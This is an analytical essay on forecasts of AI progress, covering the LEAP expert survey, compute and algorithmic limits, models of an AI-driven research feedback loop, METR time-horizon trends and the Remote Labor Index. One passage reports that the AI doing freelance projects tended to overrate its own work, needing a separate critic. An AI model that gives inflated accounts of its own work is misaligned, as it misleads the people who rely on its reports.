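The Forecasting Research Institute launched LEAP, a series of monthly surveys of experts and the public, in June 2025 and plans to run it until 2028. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports the first results. The panel began with 76 computer scientists, 76 people from industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy, along with 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. Twenty of the industry members worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. The institute asks for forecasts that it can later check, and panelists explain their reasoning.

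Forecasts differ little between professions. The institute compared pairs of expert groups on each suitable question, 408 comparisons in all, and found a statistically significant difference in 32, where chance alone would produce about 20. Individual experts disagree far more. In 2025, the median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would substantially help solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a set of famous problems in mathematics. The most optimistic quarter gave at least 81%, and the least optimistic quarter gave at most 30%.

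The median expert also expected that in 2040 AI would use 12% of American electricity and 30% of adults would use AI daily for companionship or emotional support. The median forecast was that drugs discovered by AI would account for 25% of sales from newly approved American drugs, but the top quarter of experts expected at least 50% and the bottom quarter at most 10%.

The Forecasting Research Institute also asks panelists to rate AI's likely effect by 2040 on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Credit cards are at level 7, electricity at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. In spring 2026, experts gave AI a 35% chance of being at level 8, a 24% chance of level 9 and an 11% chance of level 10. Together that is a 70% chance of an effect at least as large as electricity's.

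The same experts thought AGI much less likely by then. Multiplying the median expert's 80% chance of AGI before 2100 by a 25% chance that it comes by 2039, if it comes at all, gives about 20%. The 70% is an average and the 20% is based on a median, so the difference between them is inexact, but most of the 70% must come from futures in which AI changes society enormously without meeting LEAP's definition of AGI. The institute also asked what would enable or block AGI by 2040, but its summary doesn't list the answers.

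LEAP's demanding definition of AGI helps explain the late date, even though its cost limit is generous. A single difficult occupation could delay AGI by years, and the panel must then agree that AGI has been achieved.

The experts may also expect slow progress. In the same survey, their median date for an AI that succeeds on 80% of eight-hour software tasks was 2030. The longest time horizon at that success rate was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April 2026, and just over three hours by 8 May, before the survey had closed. Reaching eight hours would take another 1.4 doublings, and the experts' median date implies that these would take four years or more. Superforecasters expected AI to reach eight hours in 2028. These forecasts are not directly about AGI, since software is only part of cognitive work, but experts who expected faster progress in software might also have given an earlier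 AGI date.

### The disputed scenario question

In its first survey, the institute described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. It asked panelists what percentage of the panel would eventually choose each description as the best match for reality. The average answers were 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow.

Critics pointed out that even the slow scenario required a lot of progress, and there was no option for less. In that scenario, AI would handle about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person around eight hours, write literature reviews as well as a capable doctoral student, and make songs as good as a major label's. Robots in some homes would make coffee and load dishwashers.

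One of the report's authors replied that panelists could also choose the slow scenario if they expected even slower progress, and that some believed the slow scenario had already arrived. This is a reasonable defence of the question, but it makes the answers harder to interpret, because the 28% combines expectations of fairly impressive AI with expectations of very little change.

More seriously, the institute had reported the answers as probabilities, so experts appeared to give rapid progress a 23% chance. They had actually predicted what share of a panel would call progress rapid. An expert who was certain that progress would be ambiguous, and that 23% of panelists would call it rapid, should answer 23% without believing that any outcome had a 23% chance.

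Even an expert with a clear probability in mind could answer in different ways. Suppose an expert sees a 60% chance that the whole panel would call progress rapid and a 40% chance that nobody would. The average share of the panel they expect to vote "rapid" is 60%, but the most likely share is 100%. The question didn't make clear which figure to give.

By early December 2025 the institute had reworded the report to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario as the closest match to the world. The author still defended asking about the panel's future opinion, because this lets the institute score and reward answers to questions that have no other clear test. The AGI question of 2026 also depends on what the panel will think, but forecasters give the probability that a majority will agree, so the 80% is a real probability, even if the event is partly a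 matter of opinion.

### Do other forecasts support the mid-2030s?

Several forecasts in the table are about something other than broad cognitive automation. The automated coder forecast covers only coding at one kind of company. Narayanan and Kapoor are concerned with how AI changes the economy and society, which could take decades even if Edelman is right about 2035. Mertens and colleagues project that leading models will succeed at most text-based work tasks 88–97% of the time by 2030 if recent trends continue. Their projection includes only tasks that a language model can attempt, and success means work of "minimally sufficient quality", so it is not a forecast of near-complete automation by 2030. At 90% success, a model would complete ten separate tasks without a failure only about 35% of the time.

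LEAP's experts disagree more clearly with Edelman's forecast of even odds by 2035, giving about a 20% chance by 2039. Their target is somewhat stricter, but that seems to explain the gap only if the highest-skilled work takes much longer to automate than the rest. Erdil's median for remote work is also later, at about 2045, and a difference in standards doesn't explain it. The company leaders Amodei and Altman give dates earlier than 2035.

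Sevilla's median of about 2044 is easier to reconcile with the surveys. LEAP's experts give roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, and someone with similar views who was forecasting an easier target could reach 50% several years sooner.

Halstead, Hassabis and the Metaculus community provide the most direct support for the mid-2030s. The AI Impacts survey is compatible with their forecasts, even though its headline date is later. The surveyed researchers' pooled answers give an even chance of AI doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. That would include doing every cognitive task at least as well and as cheaply, so the researchers should expect an even chance of broad cognitive automation by 2042 at the latest. How much earlier they should expect it depends on how much longer they think physical work would take to automate, which AI Impacts didn't ask.

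## Will progress slow as computing power becomes harder to add, or speed up as AI does the research?

Forecasts for the 2030s depend heavily on what happens once companies can no longer add computing power as fast as they do now. By then, AI may be doing much of the research on AI, which could make up for the slower growth in compute or even speed up progress. Whether it does depends largely on how far algorithms can improve without more compute to test them on.

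Suppose training compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple every year, and growth in compute then slows to a tenth of its old rate, about 12% a year.

| | Compute, per year | Algorithms, per year | Time to a thousandfold gain in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| No slowdown | 3 times | 3 times | 3.1 years |
| Only compute slows | 1.12 times | 3 times | 5.7 years |
| Both slow | 1.12 times | 1.12 times | 31 years |

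In Epoch AI's podcast, Sevilla and Edelman assumed that compute growth and algorithmic progress would both slow. They thought better methods come mainly from large experiments, so if compute grew a tenth as fast, algorithms would also improve a tenth as fast. But if algorithms can improve without much experimental compute, one of them expected AI systems doing the research to bring about a "wildly sci-fi" world within a year.

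### Limits on computing power

For a while, companies can make their largest training runs bigger without getting more chips. Edelman expected little further growth from longer runs, but companies can also put more of their existing chips into a single run. The AI company xAI trained Grok 3 on about 80,000 chips when its cluster held between 100,000 and 200,000.

The largest reserve is the compute that companies now use for experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to final training runs. Moving all its research compute to one final run would make that run ten times larger, but OpenAI could do this only once and would have to stop the experiments that produce better algorithms.

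Beyond that, training runs can grow only as fast as the supply of chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate that the total computing power of the world's AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. If sales keep growing only about 2.5-fold a year, growth in the total will fall towards that rate. Both rates are well below the four- to fivefold annual growth in training compute since 2010.

Chips also need buildings and electricity. Construction is taking longer, and local opposition can add to the delay. In the first three months of 2026, such opposition led American developers to cancel at least 20 data-centre projects, according to figures from *The Economist* cited by Cunningham and colleagues. Cancellations over three years came to $85 billion, less than half of what Epoch AI expects the largest cluster in 2030 to cost.

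Money could become the main limit on computing power after 2030. AI companies already invest a larger share of American output than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme combined, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). If the largest cluster of 2030 costs $200 billion, the hundredfold increase that Sevilla assumed by 2034 would cost $20 trillion at the same chip prices, almost a fifth of today's world output. Cutting that to $2 trillion would require chip prices to fall by 90% in four years.

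Better AI brings in more revenue, which pays for more chips. Cunningham and colleagues count this as a separate feedback loop, but expect it to work more slowly than one that runs through software. For now, outside investors fund most of AI companies' spending, so growth also depends on what those investors expect.

Data may run short too. Chan and colleagues project that after 2028 the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress. In mathematics and programming, companies work around this by letting a model attempt problems and training it on whether the attempts succeed. That is harder in fields such as biology, where checking an answer can require a slow and expensive experiment.

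### How better software could speed up research

Software improvements have already saved a lot of computing power. Cunningham and colleagues say algorithmic progress cut the training time needed to match GPT-2 by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. If AI could do the research behind these improvements, each one would let a company run more AI researchers on the same chips, and those researchers might find the next improvement sooner.

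Chan and colleagues describe this loop with an equation that economists use for innovation:

growth rate of *A* = *E*^λ × *A*^(−β)

*A* is software efficiency and *E* is the amount of research labour. The exponent λ measures how much progress increases with more research labour, and β measures how much harder improvements become to find as the software gets better.

Once AI does all the research, doubling *A* lets a company run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. *E* therefore rises in proportion to *A*, and the growth rate becomes proportional to *A*^(λ−β). If λ/β is above 1, this exponent is positive, and progress keeps accelerating even if the company adds no chips.

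The table shows three doublings of efficiency with β set to 1.01. The first takes 4.5 months, roughly the recent pace of software progress. The λ of 1.4 is Chan and colleagues' figure, while 0.7 is invented for comparison.

| Doubling | λ = 1.4 (λ/β = 1.39) | λ = 0.7 (λ/β = 0.69) |
|---|---|---|
| First | 4.5 months | 4.5 months |
| Second | 3.4 months | 5.6 months |
| Third | 2.6 months | 6.9 months |
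| Total | 10.5 months | 17 months |

After the first doubling, there are twice as many AI researchers and improvements are 2.01 times harder to find. With λ at 1.4, the larger workforce is 2.64 times as productive, so progress speeds up by a factor of 1.31 and the next doubling takes 76% as long as the first. With λ at 0.7, the workforce is only 1.62 times as productive, so the next doubling takes 24% longer than the first, and each one after that takes longer still.

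Chan and colleagues calculate that, at the higher value, progress would reach ten times today's pace after about a year and a half.

The estimates behind this are very uncertain. They come from an earlier study of three areas of AI research, which put λ/β between 1.2 and 1.9. But two of the three 90% intervals extend below 1, and the widest runs from 0.38 to 2.7. The study used the number of people publishing papers as its count of researchers. Its data also came from years when compute was growing quickly, so some of the gains it attributes to better software may have needed more compute. But most such estimates leave out improvements made after a model's main training, and including them would raise the ratio.

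A λ of 1.4 is also surprisingly high. It means doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress, although Chan and colleagues themselves expect extra researchers to duplicate some of each other's work. If λ were 1 and λ/β stayed the same, the tenfold acceleration would take almost two years instead of a year and a half.

The time it takes to go round the loop once could also limit progress. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026) calls this the "generation time" in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, and shows that growth cannot head towards infinity by a fixed date unless the generation time quickly shrinks towards zero. In Chan and colleagues' example, the ninth doubling would take about two weeks, but a large training run can take three months or more. A company could keep improving the same model instead of training a new one, though nobody knows how much it could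 gain that way.

### Would a shortage of compute stop the loop?

Full automation could increase research labour at least a thousandfold. Leading companies now employ thousands of researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough computing power to run the equivalent of about 20 million researchers, if AI with expert ability needs no more computing power than today's systems. Their range is 2 million to 200 million.

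In the equation above, a thousand times as many researchers would make progress 126 times faster, even with λ at only 0.7. But that equation leaves out the compute researchers need to test their ideas. Their work and their experiments are *complements* if more of one is of little use without more of the other, and *substitutes* if researchers can make up for fewer experiments by choosing and designing them better.

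Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is above 1 for substitutes and below 1 for complements. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, combine research compute *K* and research labour *L* into total research effort *F*:

*F* = (γ*K*^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)*L*^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

The weight γ sets the relative importance of compute. With equal weights and no extra compute, a thousandfold increase in researchers has these effects:

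| σ | Increase in research effort |
|---|---|
| 2.58 | 330 times |
| 1 | 32 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0 | None |

When σ is below 1, adding researchers cannot raise research effort above a certain ceiling. The loop could then accelerate without limit only if ideas became easier to find as software improved. Whitfill and Wu think this is unlikely, because if ideas did become easier to find, human researchers could produce an intelligence explosion without help from AI.

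They tried to estimate σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over those years, and σ is high if the companies responded by buying much more compute per employee. The estimate was 2.58, which implies that compute and labour are strong substitutes.

But as models grow, researchers may need larger experiments to find out what works. Whitfill and Wu therefore made a second estimate, using as the input the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest model. They estimated σ at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. Better algorithms don't increase the number of these experiments a company can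 run, because they reduce the computing power needed for the experiments and for the largest model by the same proportion.

The data can't show which version is right, partly because there are only 27 observations, one for each company in each year. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This makes the number of large experiments constant by assumption, and they acknowledge that the second estimate "could be badly wrong" as a result. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate for the same company and year that implies OpenAI used nine times as much compute for experiments as for final training runs, not a third as much. Cunningham's group, which includes Whitfill and Wu, calls the earlier findings inconclusive.

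The second version is close to how Sevilla and Edelman think research works. It would be too pessimistic if small experiments reliably showed what works in large models. Researchers can already use small experiments to predict some results in large models, but Chan and colleagues say it is unclear whether the experiments researchers need will have to grow with the models.

Compute for training could also be scarce. Some algorithms help large models much more than small ones, so they bring little benefit until a company has enough compute for a larger run. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case in which capability equals training compute multiplied by the smaller of algorithm quality and training compute. If training compute is 10, improving algorithm quality from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but improving it further to 1,000 leaves capability at 100.

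Newer work hasn't settled the question. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models in more detail how AI takes over research labour, but explicitly leaves out shortages of compute for both training and experiments.

### How the AI Futures model handles the loop

The AI Futures model, which produced some of the early dates for the automated coder, treats compute and labour as slight complements. AI automates coding in the model's first stage. In the second stage, it automates "research taste", the ability to choose useful experiments and learn from them. An intelligence explosion can follow in the third stage.

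The model combines compute and coding labour into "experiment throughput", *X*:

*X* = (α*C*^ρ + (1−α)*L*^ρ)^(1/ρ)

*C* and *L* are experimental compute and coding labour, adjusted for diminishing returns. For labour, the adjustment is roughly a square root, so a thousand times as many coders count as only 32 times as many. The central value of ρ is −0.155, equivalent to a σ of 0.87. If compute and labour had equal weights, a thousandfold increase in coders would raise throughput only about 4.5-fold.

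Better taste can raise output further without extra compute, because each experiment yields more progress. The model assumes that a researcher at the 99.9th percentile has 3.7 times the taste of the median researcher. In the model, AI's taste improves as effective compute grows and can exceed the human range. If the same pattern continued, an AI as far above those top researchers as they are above the median would have almost 14 times the median researcher's taste.

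This explains how someone can accept that compute limits research and still expect very fast progress. But it is hard to test, since no researcher has ever been that good. In the Epoch AI podcast, one speaker, probably Sevilla, suspected that there is a limit to how cleverly experiments can be chosen. He expected that a million scientists looking for the best next experiment would settle on one that others would recognise as a good idea, not one too brilliant to understand.

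AI Futures has lowered its estimates of how much AI will speed up research before it can do all the coding. In 2025 several of its researchers published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which the loop takes off in 2027. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland says that AI in the scenario makes software progress 1.5 times faster by early 2026. Going from automated coding to superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best people at every cognitive task, then takes about a year. The model that AI Futures released in December 2025 put full coding automation three to five years later than the previous model did, largely because it used lower estimates of the speed-up before that point. In 2026 the group also began accounting for the time needed to train new models with improved algorithms, which makes a very fast explosion less likely.

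### Evidence from AI companies

Most direct evidence about AI doing AI research comes from the companies that make the AI. Chan and colleagues and Cunningham and colleagues cite these figures:

| Measure | Result | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development that AI completes with only high-level supervision | About 1% in early 2026, 26% in August | Anthropic, using its own models as raters |
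| Lines of code merged per engineer per day | Up about 8-fold from 2024 to mid-2026 | Anthropic |
| Research decisions on which AI did better than people | 50% for 2025 models, 64% in April 2026 | Anthropic |
| Productivity gain from AI | About 4-fold | Anthropic staff's own estimates |
| Share of research compute used for coding by AI | Up 100-fold in six months | OpenAI, July 2026 |
| Productivity gain from AI | 1.4- to 2-fold | Technical workers' own estimates, in a METR survey |

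Anthropic's 26% measures how much of the work AI does, not how much faster research goes. If the 26% is a share of working time, and AI did that part instantly while the rest took as long as before, research would be about 1.35 times as fast. The gain could be larger if AI also helped people with the rest, or smaller if they had to spend time checking its work.

OpenAI's hundredfold increase is also hard to interpret without knowing where it started. A rise from 0.01% to 1% of research compute would matter much less than a rise from 0.5% to 50%. Still, the increase shows that OpenAI thinks AI coders are worth much more compute than before, which is more informative than a survey in which staff say they find AI useful.

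People can also misjudge how much AI helps them. A 2025 trial found that experienced programmers were less productive when they used the AI tools available early that year. Those tools were much weaker than today's, so the trial is weak evidence about current productivity, but it is a reason for caution about the two sets of self-reported gains.

The best AI systems can now complete AI research tasks that take experts hours or days, according to Chan and colleagues, up from tasks that took experts seconds in 2023. On tasks with a measurable goal, such as making a program run faster, they generally do better than people given 8 to 40 hours, but they do worse at working out why something has gone wrong. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, fails some of the company's own debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete.

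### Is the loop strong enough to sustain itself?

Cunningham and colleagues used some of these figures to estimate whether AI progress could now keep accelerating without more staff or compute. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many tests into one score. On past trends, a tenfold improvement in algorithms adds about 15 points.

They also assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each grown about threefold a year. If that relationship holds, another tenfold improvement in algorithms needs about ten times the research effort. The loop therefore sustains itself only if the 15 points gained from one tenfold improvement raise research effort about tenfold, or roughly 15% per point, compounded.

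To estimate the actual figure, they compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. If the earlier model made no difference to productivity and the later one raised it fourfold, as Anthropic's staff reported, productivity rose about 9% per point. To reach the threshold, it would have had to rise more than ninefold over the same 16 points.

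Even 9% is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff overestimated their productivity. Faster engineers also don't speed up research in proportion, because research depends on compute too. METR's survey range of 1.4 to 2 would give only about 2–4% per point.

But the threshold could be too high. Cunningham and colleagues used an estimate that algorithms improve threefold a year, and they list a more recent estimate of tenfold. If research effort still grew threefold, the higher estimate would lower the threshold to about 7%, and the loop would already be strong enough on the staff's figures. If effort has recently grown faster than that, as OpenAI's increased use of AI coders suggests, the threshold would rise again. Cunningham and colleagues also think the gain per point has been rising, so an average since early 2025 would understate the current gain.

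Chan and colleagues likewise conclude that productivity gains haven't reached the threshold but are probably approaching it. They rely on Cunningham and colleagues' calculation, so their conclusion isn't independent confirmation. Chan's co-authors include senior figures at OpenAI and Anthropic, who know more than outsiders about what is happening there but also have a stake in how people see it.

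Even a self-sustaining loop could run out quickly if AI improves only part of the process. Suppose that two steps in training each use half the compute. If AI reduces the compute for one of them to almost nothing, the total only halves, and further progress depends on the other step. Cunningham and colleagues expect such "growth spurts", and they think an acceleration in narrow abilities is more likely in the near term than a broad one. AI could then improve very quickly at programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, but only slowly at work that is harder to check.

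## Which cognitive tasks would be automated last?

Forecasters who put full cognitive automation well after 2030 often expect some hard tasks to remain after AI can do everything else. Sevilla's date of 2034 includes about four years after 2030 for a "long tail" of tasks, which he described on the Epoch AI podcast as ones people are unusually well suited to, such as staying coherent through a long effort. Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founders, made a similar argument in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and put AGI about a decade away.

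AI will not have automated every cognitive task until it masters the last one, so even a few hard tasks can delay that date. Suppose cognitive work consists of 100 kinds of task, and AI has a 99% chance of mastering each by 2034. If those chances were independent, AI would have only a 37% chance of mastering all 100 by then. The real figure would be higher, because a better model improves at many tasks at once.

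### Why some tasks might hold out

Reinforcement learning, or training on successful attempts, has made models much better at coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the result. It is harder to use when success is poorly defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A year-long project gives only one result a year, and it may never be clear which decision made it succeed or fail.

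Much office work also depends on context that nobody has written down in one place. An accountant may know that a client's December invoices always arrive late, that the finance director dislikes surprises and that last year's odd figure was a typing error. A model can use such facts only if someone supplies them or it can find them.

Learning on the job is a related problem. An employee usually remembers a correction months later, but a language model's internal settings normally stay fixed while customers use it, so it keeps a correction only if some system stores it and shows it to the model again. Earlier models working on a long programming job had to compress their history into summaries, and each summary could leave out why a fix had failed. GPT-6 Astra can keep notes and search its earlier work, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra*. Notes solve the problem of forgotten facts, but they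 may not replace practice, since reading a full record of someone's first hundred negotiations doesn't make a person a good negotiator.

Unreliability could also delay automation, because a system can do well on average and still fail in ways that no competent person would. Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which Narayanan and Kapoor wrote with Kokotajlo, Lifland and others, gives the example of booking a flight to Paris, where a human travel agent might choose an inconvenient departure time but wouldn't book a flight to London. None of the writers would be very surprised if AI still made mistakes of that kind at the end of 2029.

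The newest evidence on judgement comes from *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which updated METR's measurements in November with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one task, models had to design new tests of AI for METR's researchers to score. The researchers considered none of them useful, Newsroom America reports. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

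OpenAI's researchers describe a similar weakness in AI. They think they are still better than AI at choosing promising research directions and judging the quality of code, data and scientific writing, according to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Researchers in post-training and safety credited people with all the main ideas behind the company's latest models. Some in pre-training said they had developed ideas jointly with AI. One pre-training researcher thought he was better than AI at telling which ideas deserved attention, but wasn't at all sure this would last.

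### Have such lists been overtaken before?

That researcher's doubt is reasonable, because AI has repeatedly done things sooner than forecasters expected. In the scenario Sevilla considered most likely in September 2025, AI would do most of the work on one famous problem in mathematics or physics by the end of the decade. About a year later, AI helped settle a mathematics problem that had been open for 87 years, Rodriguez recounts in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI*. This at least comes close to fulfilling the prediction, several years early, though whether it does fulfil it depends on how famous the problem was and how much AI contributed.

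Shorter-term forecasts have also underestimated the pace of AI progress. Forecasting Research reports that the median LEAP expert predicted a longest 80% time horizon of 3.4 hours at the end of 2026, and that Anthropic's Mythos Preview almost reached this before the survey closed. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Quickly, There's No Time* that in November, Patel and several others moved their forecasts to earlier dates after METR reported on how AI was speeding up work at Anthropic.

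Most of these surprises were in mathematics and programming, where a computer can often check the answer. They are weaker evidence about tasks that people expect to be automated late because nobody can check the results quickly.

Sevilla also told listeners not to rely on his examples. He was confident that some cognitive tasks would take longer to automate than others, but said he couldn't tell which. Edelman agreed with the general claim but doubted most of Sevilla's examples, one of which, fine motor control, is a robotics problem rather than a cognitive one. Because the argument doesn't depend on any particular task, it is hard to refute by pointing to tasks that were automated surprisingly early. It is also hard to test, and it gives little help in estimating whether the remaining tasks will take four years or forty to automate.

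### Extending the time horizon to a working year

Time horizons seem to provide a way to estimate when AI could complete long projects. In spring 2026, METR put the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. A working year is about 2,000 hours, which is 125 times as long, or log₂ 125 ≈ 7 doublings. Counting from May 2026, the horizon would reach a working year in about 28 months (September 2028) if it doubles every four months, or about 49 months (June 2030) if it doubles every seven.

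METR originally estimated the doubling time at seven months. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put it at 131 days, a little over four months, for the period since 2023. The blog post *METR Time Horizons* forecasts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. Companies have been able to increase reinforcement learning quickly because it started as a small part of their computing budgets, but they can't do that once it is a large part.

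Progress could also be speeding up. Since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have grown at about 1.9 times their earlier rate, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*, a news report on METR's study of the company. If that halved the doubling time to two months, the length of task AI can complete would reach a working year in the second half of 2027. But the four-month estimate may already include some of the acceleration. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also acknowledges that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the assessment's reasoning.

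Errors in timing the human workers have a fairly small effect on METR's trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the trend with more realistic uncertainty about how long people took to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but that is only 1.2 doublings, or about five months at the faster pace. The analysis couldn't test whether METR had used more skilled people on the harder tasks, a difference that could change the doubling time.

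The required success rate matters much more, because a model's 50% horizon is always much longer than its 80% horizon. For Claude Opus 4.6, the two were about 12 hours and 70 minutes in October 2026, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short. If Mythos Preview's 50% horizon was 16 hours and its 80% horizon 3.1 hours, extending its success curve gives a 99% horizon of roughly four minutes.

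| Success rate | Horizon in May 2026 | Doublings to 2,000 hours | Date if doubling every 4 months | Date if doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours | 7.0 | September 2028 | June 2030 |
| 80% | 3.1 hours | 9.3 | June 2029 | October 2031 |
| 99% | About 4 minutes | 14.8 | April 2031 | January 2035 |

The bottom row is very uncertain because it relies on the shape of the curve far from most of the data. Even someone who fully accepts METR's trend can get any date from 2028 to 2035, depending on the success rate they require and how fast they assume the trend runs. Few employers would give an AI a year-long project that it had a 50% chance of failing, though they might if they could easily check its work along the way.

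METR warns that the tasks behind these figures cannot reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. Estimates below 16 hours were already very uncertain, with a 95% interval of 5 to 61 hours for Opus 4.6. Increasing the horizon by the same multiple may also be harder at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks lasting from 2 to 30 minutes were about equally difficult for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Some of the early growth in horizons may have come from crossing this range, which would make the early trend a poor guide to later growth.

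It is also unclear what a 2,000-hour horizon would mean for a job. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* counts something as one task only if it can't easily be split into independent pieces, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as one-hour tasks rather than one 1,000-hour task. A call-centre worker spends most of the year on calls lasting a few minutes, which AI could take over without a long horizon. Someone running a drug trial, however, has to connect decisions made many months apart.

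### From tidy tasks to real work

METR's tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and results that a program can score. The people whose times METR uses are skilled but new to the task, so METR compares them to new hires or freelance contractors. Someone who already knew the project would often finish much sooner. METR has found that AI does worse on messier tasks and scores substantially lower when people judge the whole result than when automatic checks do.

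Length also explains only part of why some tasks are difficult for AI. METR looked at GPT-5, which has a time horizon of a little over two hours, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. It always succeeded on about a third of them and always failed on another third, so repeated attempts wouldn't help with that second group.

Figures from inside AI companies show how agents do on real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often they complete its researchers' tasks on their own:

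| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The October agents did better on tasks of four to eight hours than the March agents did on tasks half as long. At that level of success, the length of task agents could handle had more than doubled in seven months. But a 46% success rate on tasks of two to four hours is far lower than would be expected from a 16-hour horizon.

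The kind of work affected agents' success more than its length did. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 29% at building environments to train and test models and 25% at writing code for the systems that run finished models, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*.

Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that forecasters have badly overestimated AI, based on these figures and similar ones from Google. He calculates an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure is adjusted for impossible requests and faulty tools. Extrapolating from METR's tests gives horizons 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's.

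Some of that gap comes from which human workers were timed. Naam cites one estimate that an expert who knows the field can be up to ten times as fast as the people METR timed, which would leave a gap of only three- or fourfold. AI's time horizon would have to double about 13 times to grow from 16 minutes in October 2026 to 2,000 hours. It would reach 2,000 hours in early 2031 if it doubled every four months, or in spring 2034 if it doubled every seven.

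Naam doubts that the horizon will double so quickly. He finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations from METR's chart would predict. This is consistent with the fast rise in success on long tasks if agents are learning to attempt longer work before they become reliable on short work. But OpenAI warns that researchers may have given agents different tasks as the models improved. If the newer tasks are harder, the figures understate progress.

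### Testing whole freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, tests AI on 240 complete freelance projects in 23 fields, including architecture, video animation, data analysis and game development. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, the projects represent more than 6,000 hours of professional work worth over $140,000, an average of about 25 hours and $600 each. The AI gets the client's brief and files, and human judges compare its work with the professional's. The "automation rate" is the share of projects on which they judge the AI's work to be at least as good.

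When Ren, Hausenloy and colleagues (2025) introduced the test, the best agent scored 2.5%. Less than a year later, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 15.8% according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, or 16.1% according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%.

Part of the increase came from how the newer models were set up, so it overstates how much the models themselves improved. They had more than 30 professional applications, up to 24 hours for each project and a second AI that criticised drafts until it approved them. The Center found the critic especially useful because the AI doing the work tended to overrate its own work. Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 a project, three times the others', because it costs more to run. A firm could set up its agents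 in much the same way, so the scores are still a fair guide to what AI can do.

Fable 5 does far better on conventional coding tests. LeoDex's *Claude Fable 5 tops Epoch Index, dominates SWE-Bench Pro vs GPT-5.5* reports that it scored 80.3% on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software engineering tasks. The gap between 80% and 16% is partly due to subject matter, since many of the freelance projects, such as designing an engagement ring, require visual skill and the use of design software, and a model can be excellent at programming but still do such work poorly.

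AI's success rate on these projects doesn't fall as the time a person would need rises. Models take minutes to finish some digital art and coding projects that would take a person hours, but they fail at jobs that take a person less time, such as transcribing music. The Center therefore decided not to calculate a time horizon. Extrapolating to a working year assumes that longer work is harder for AI, which isn't true across this wider range of jobs.

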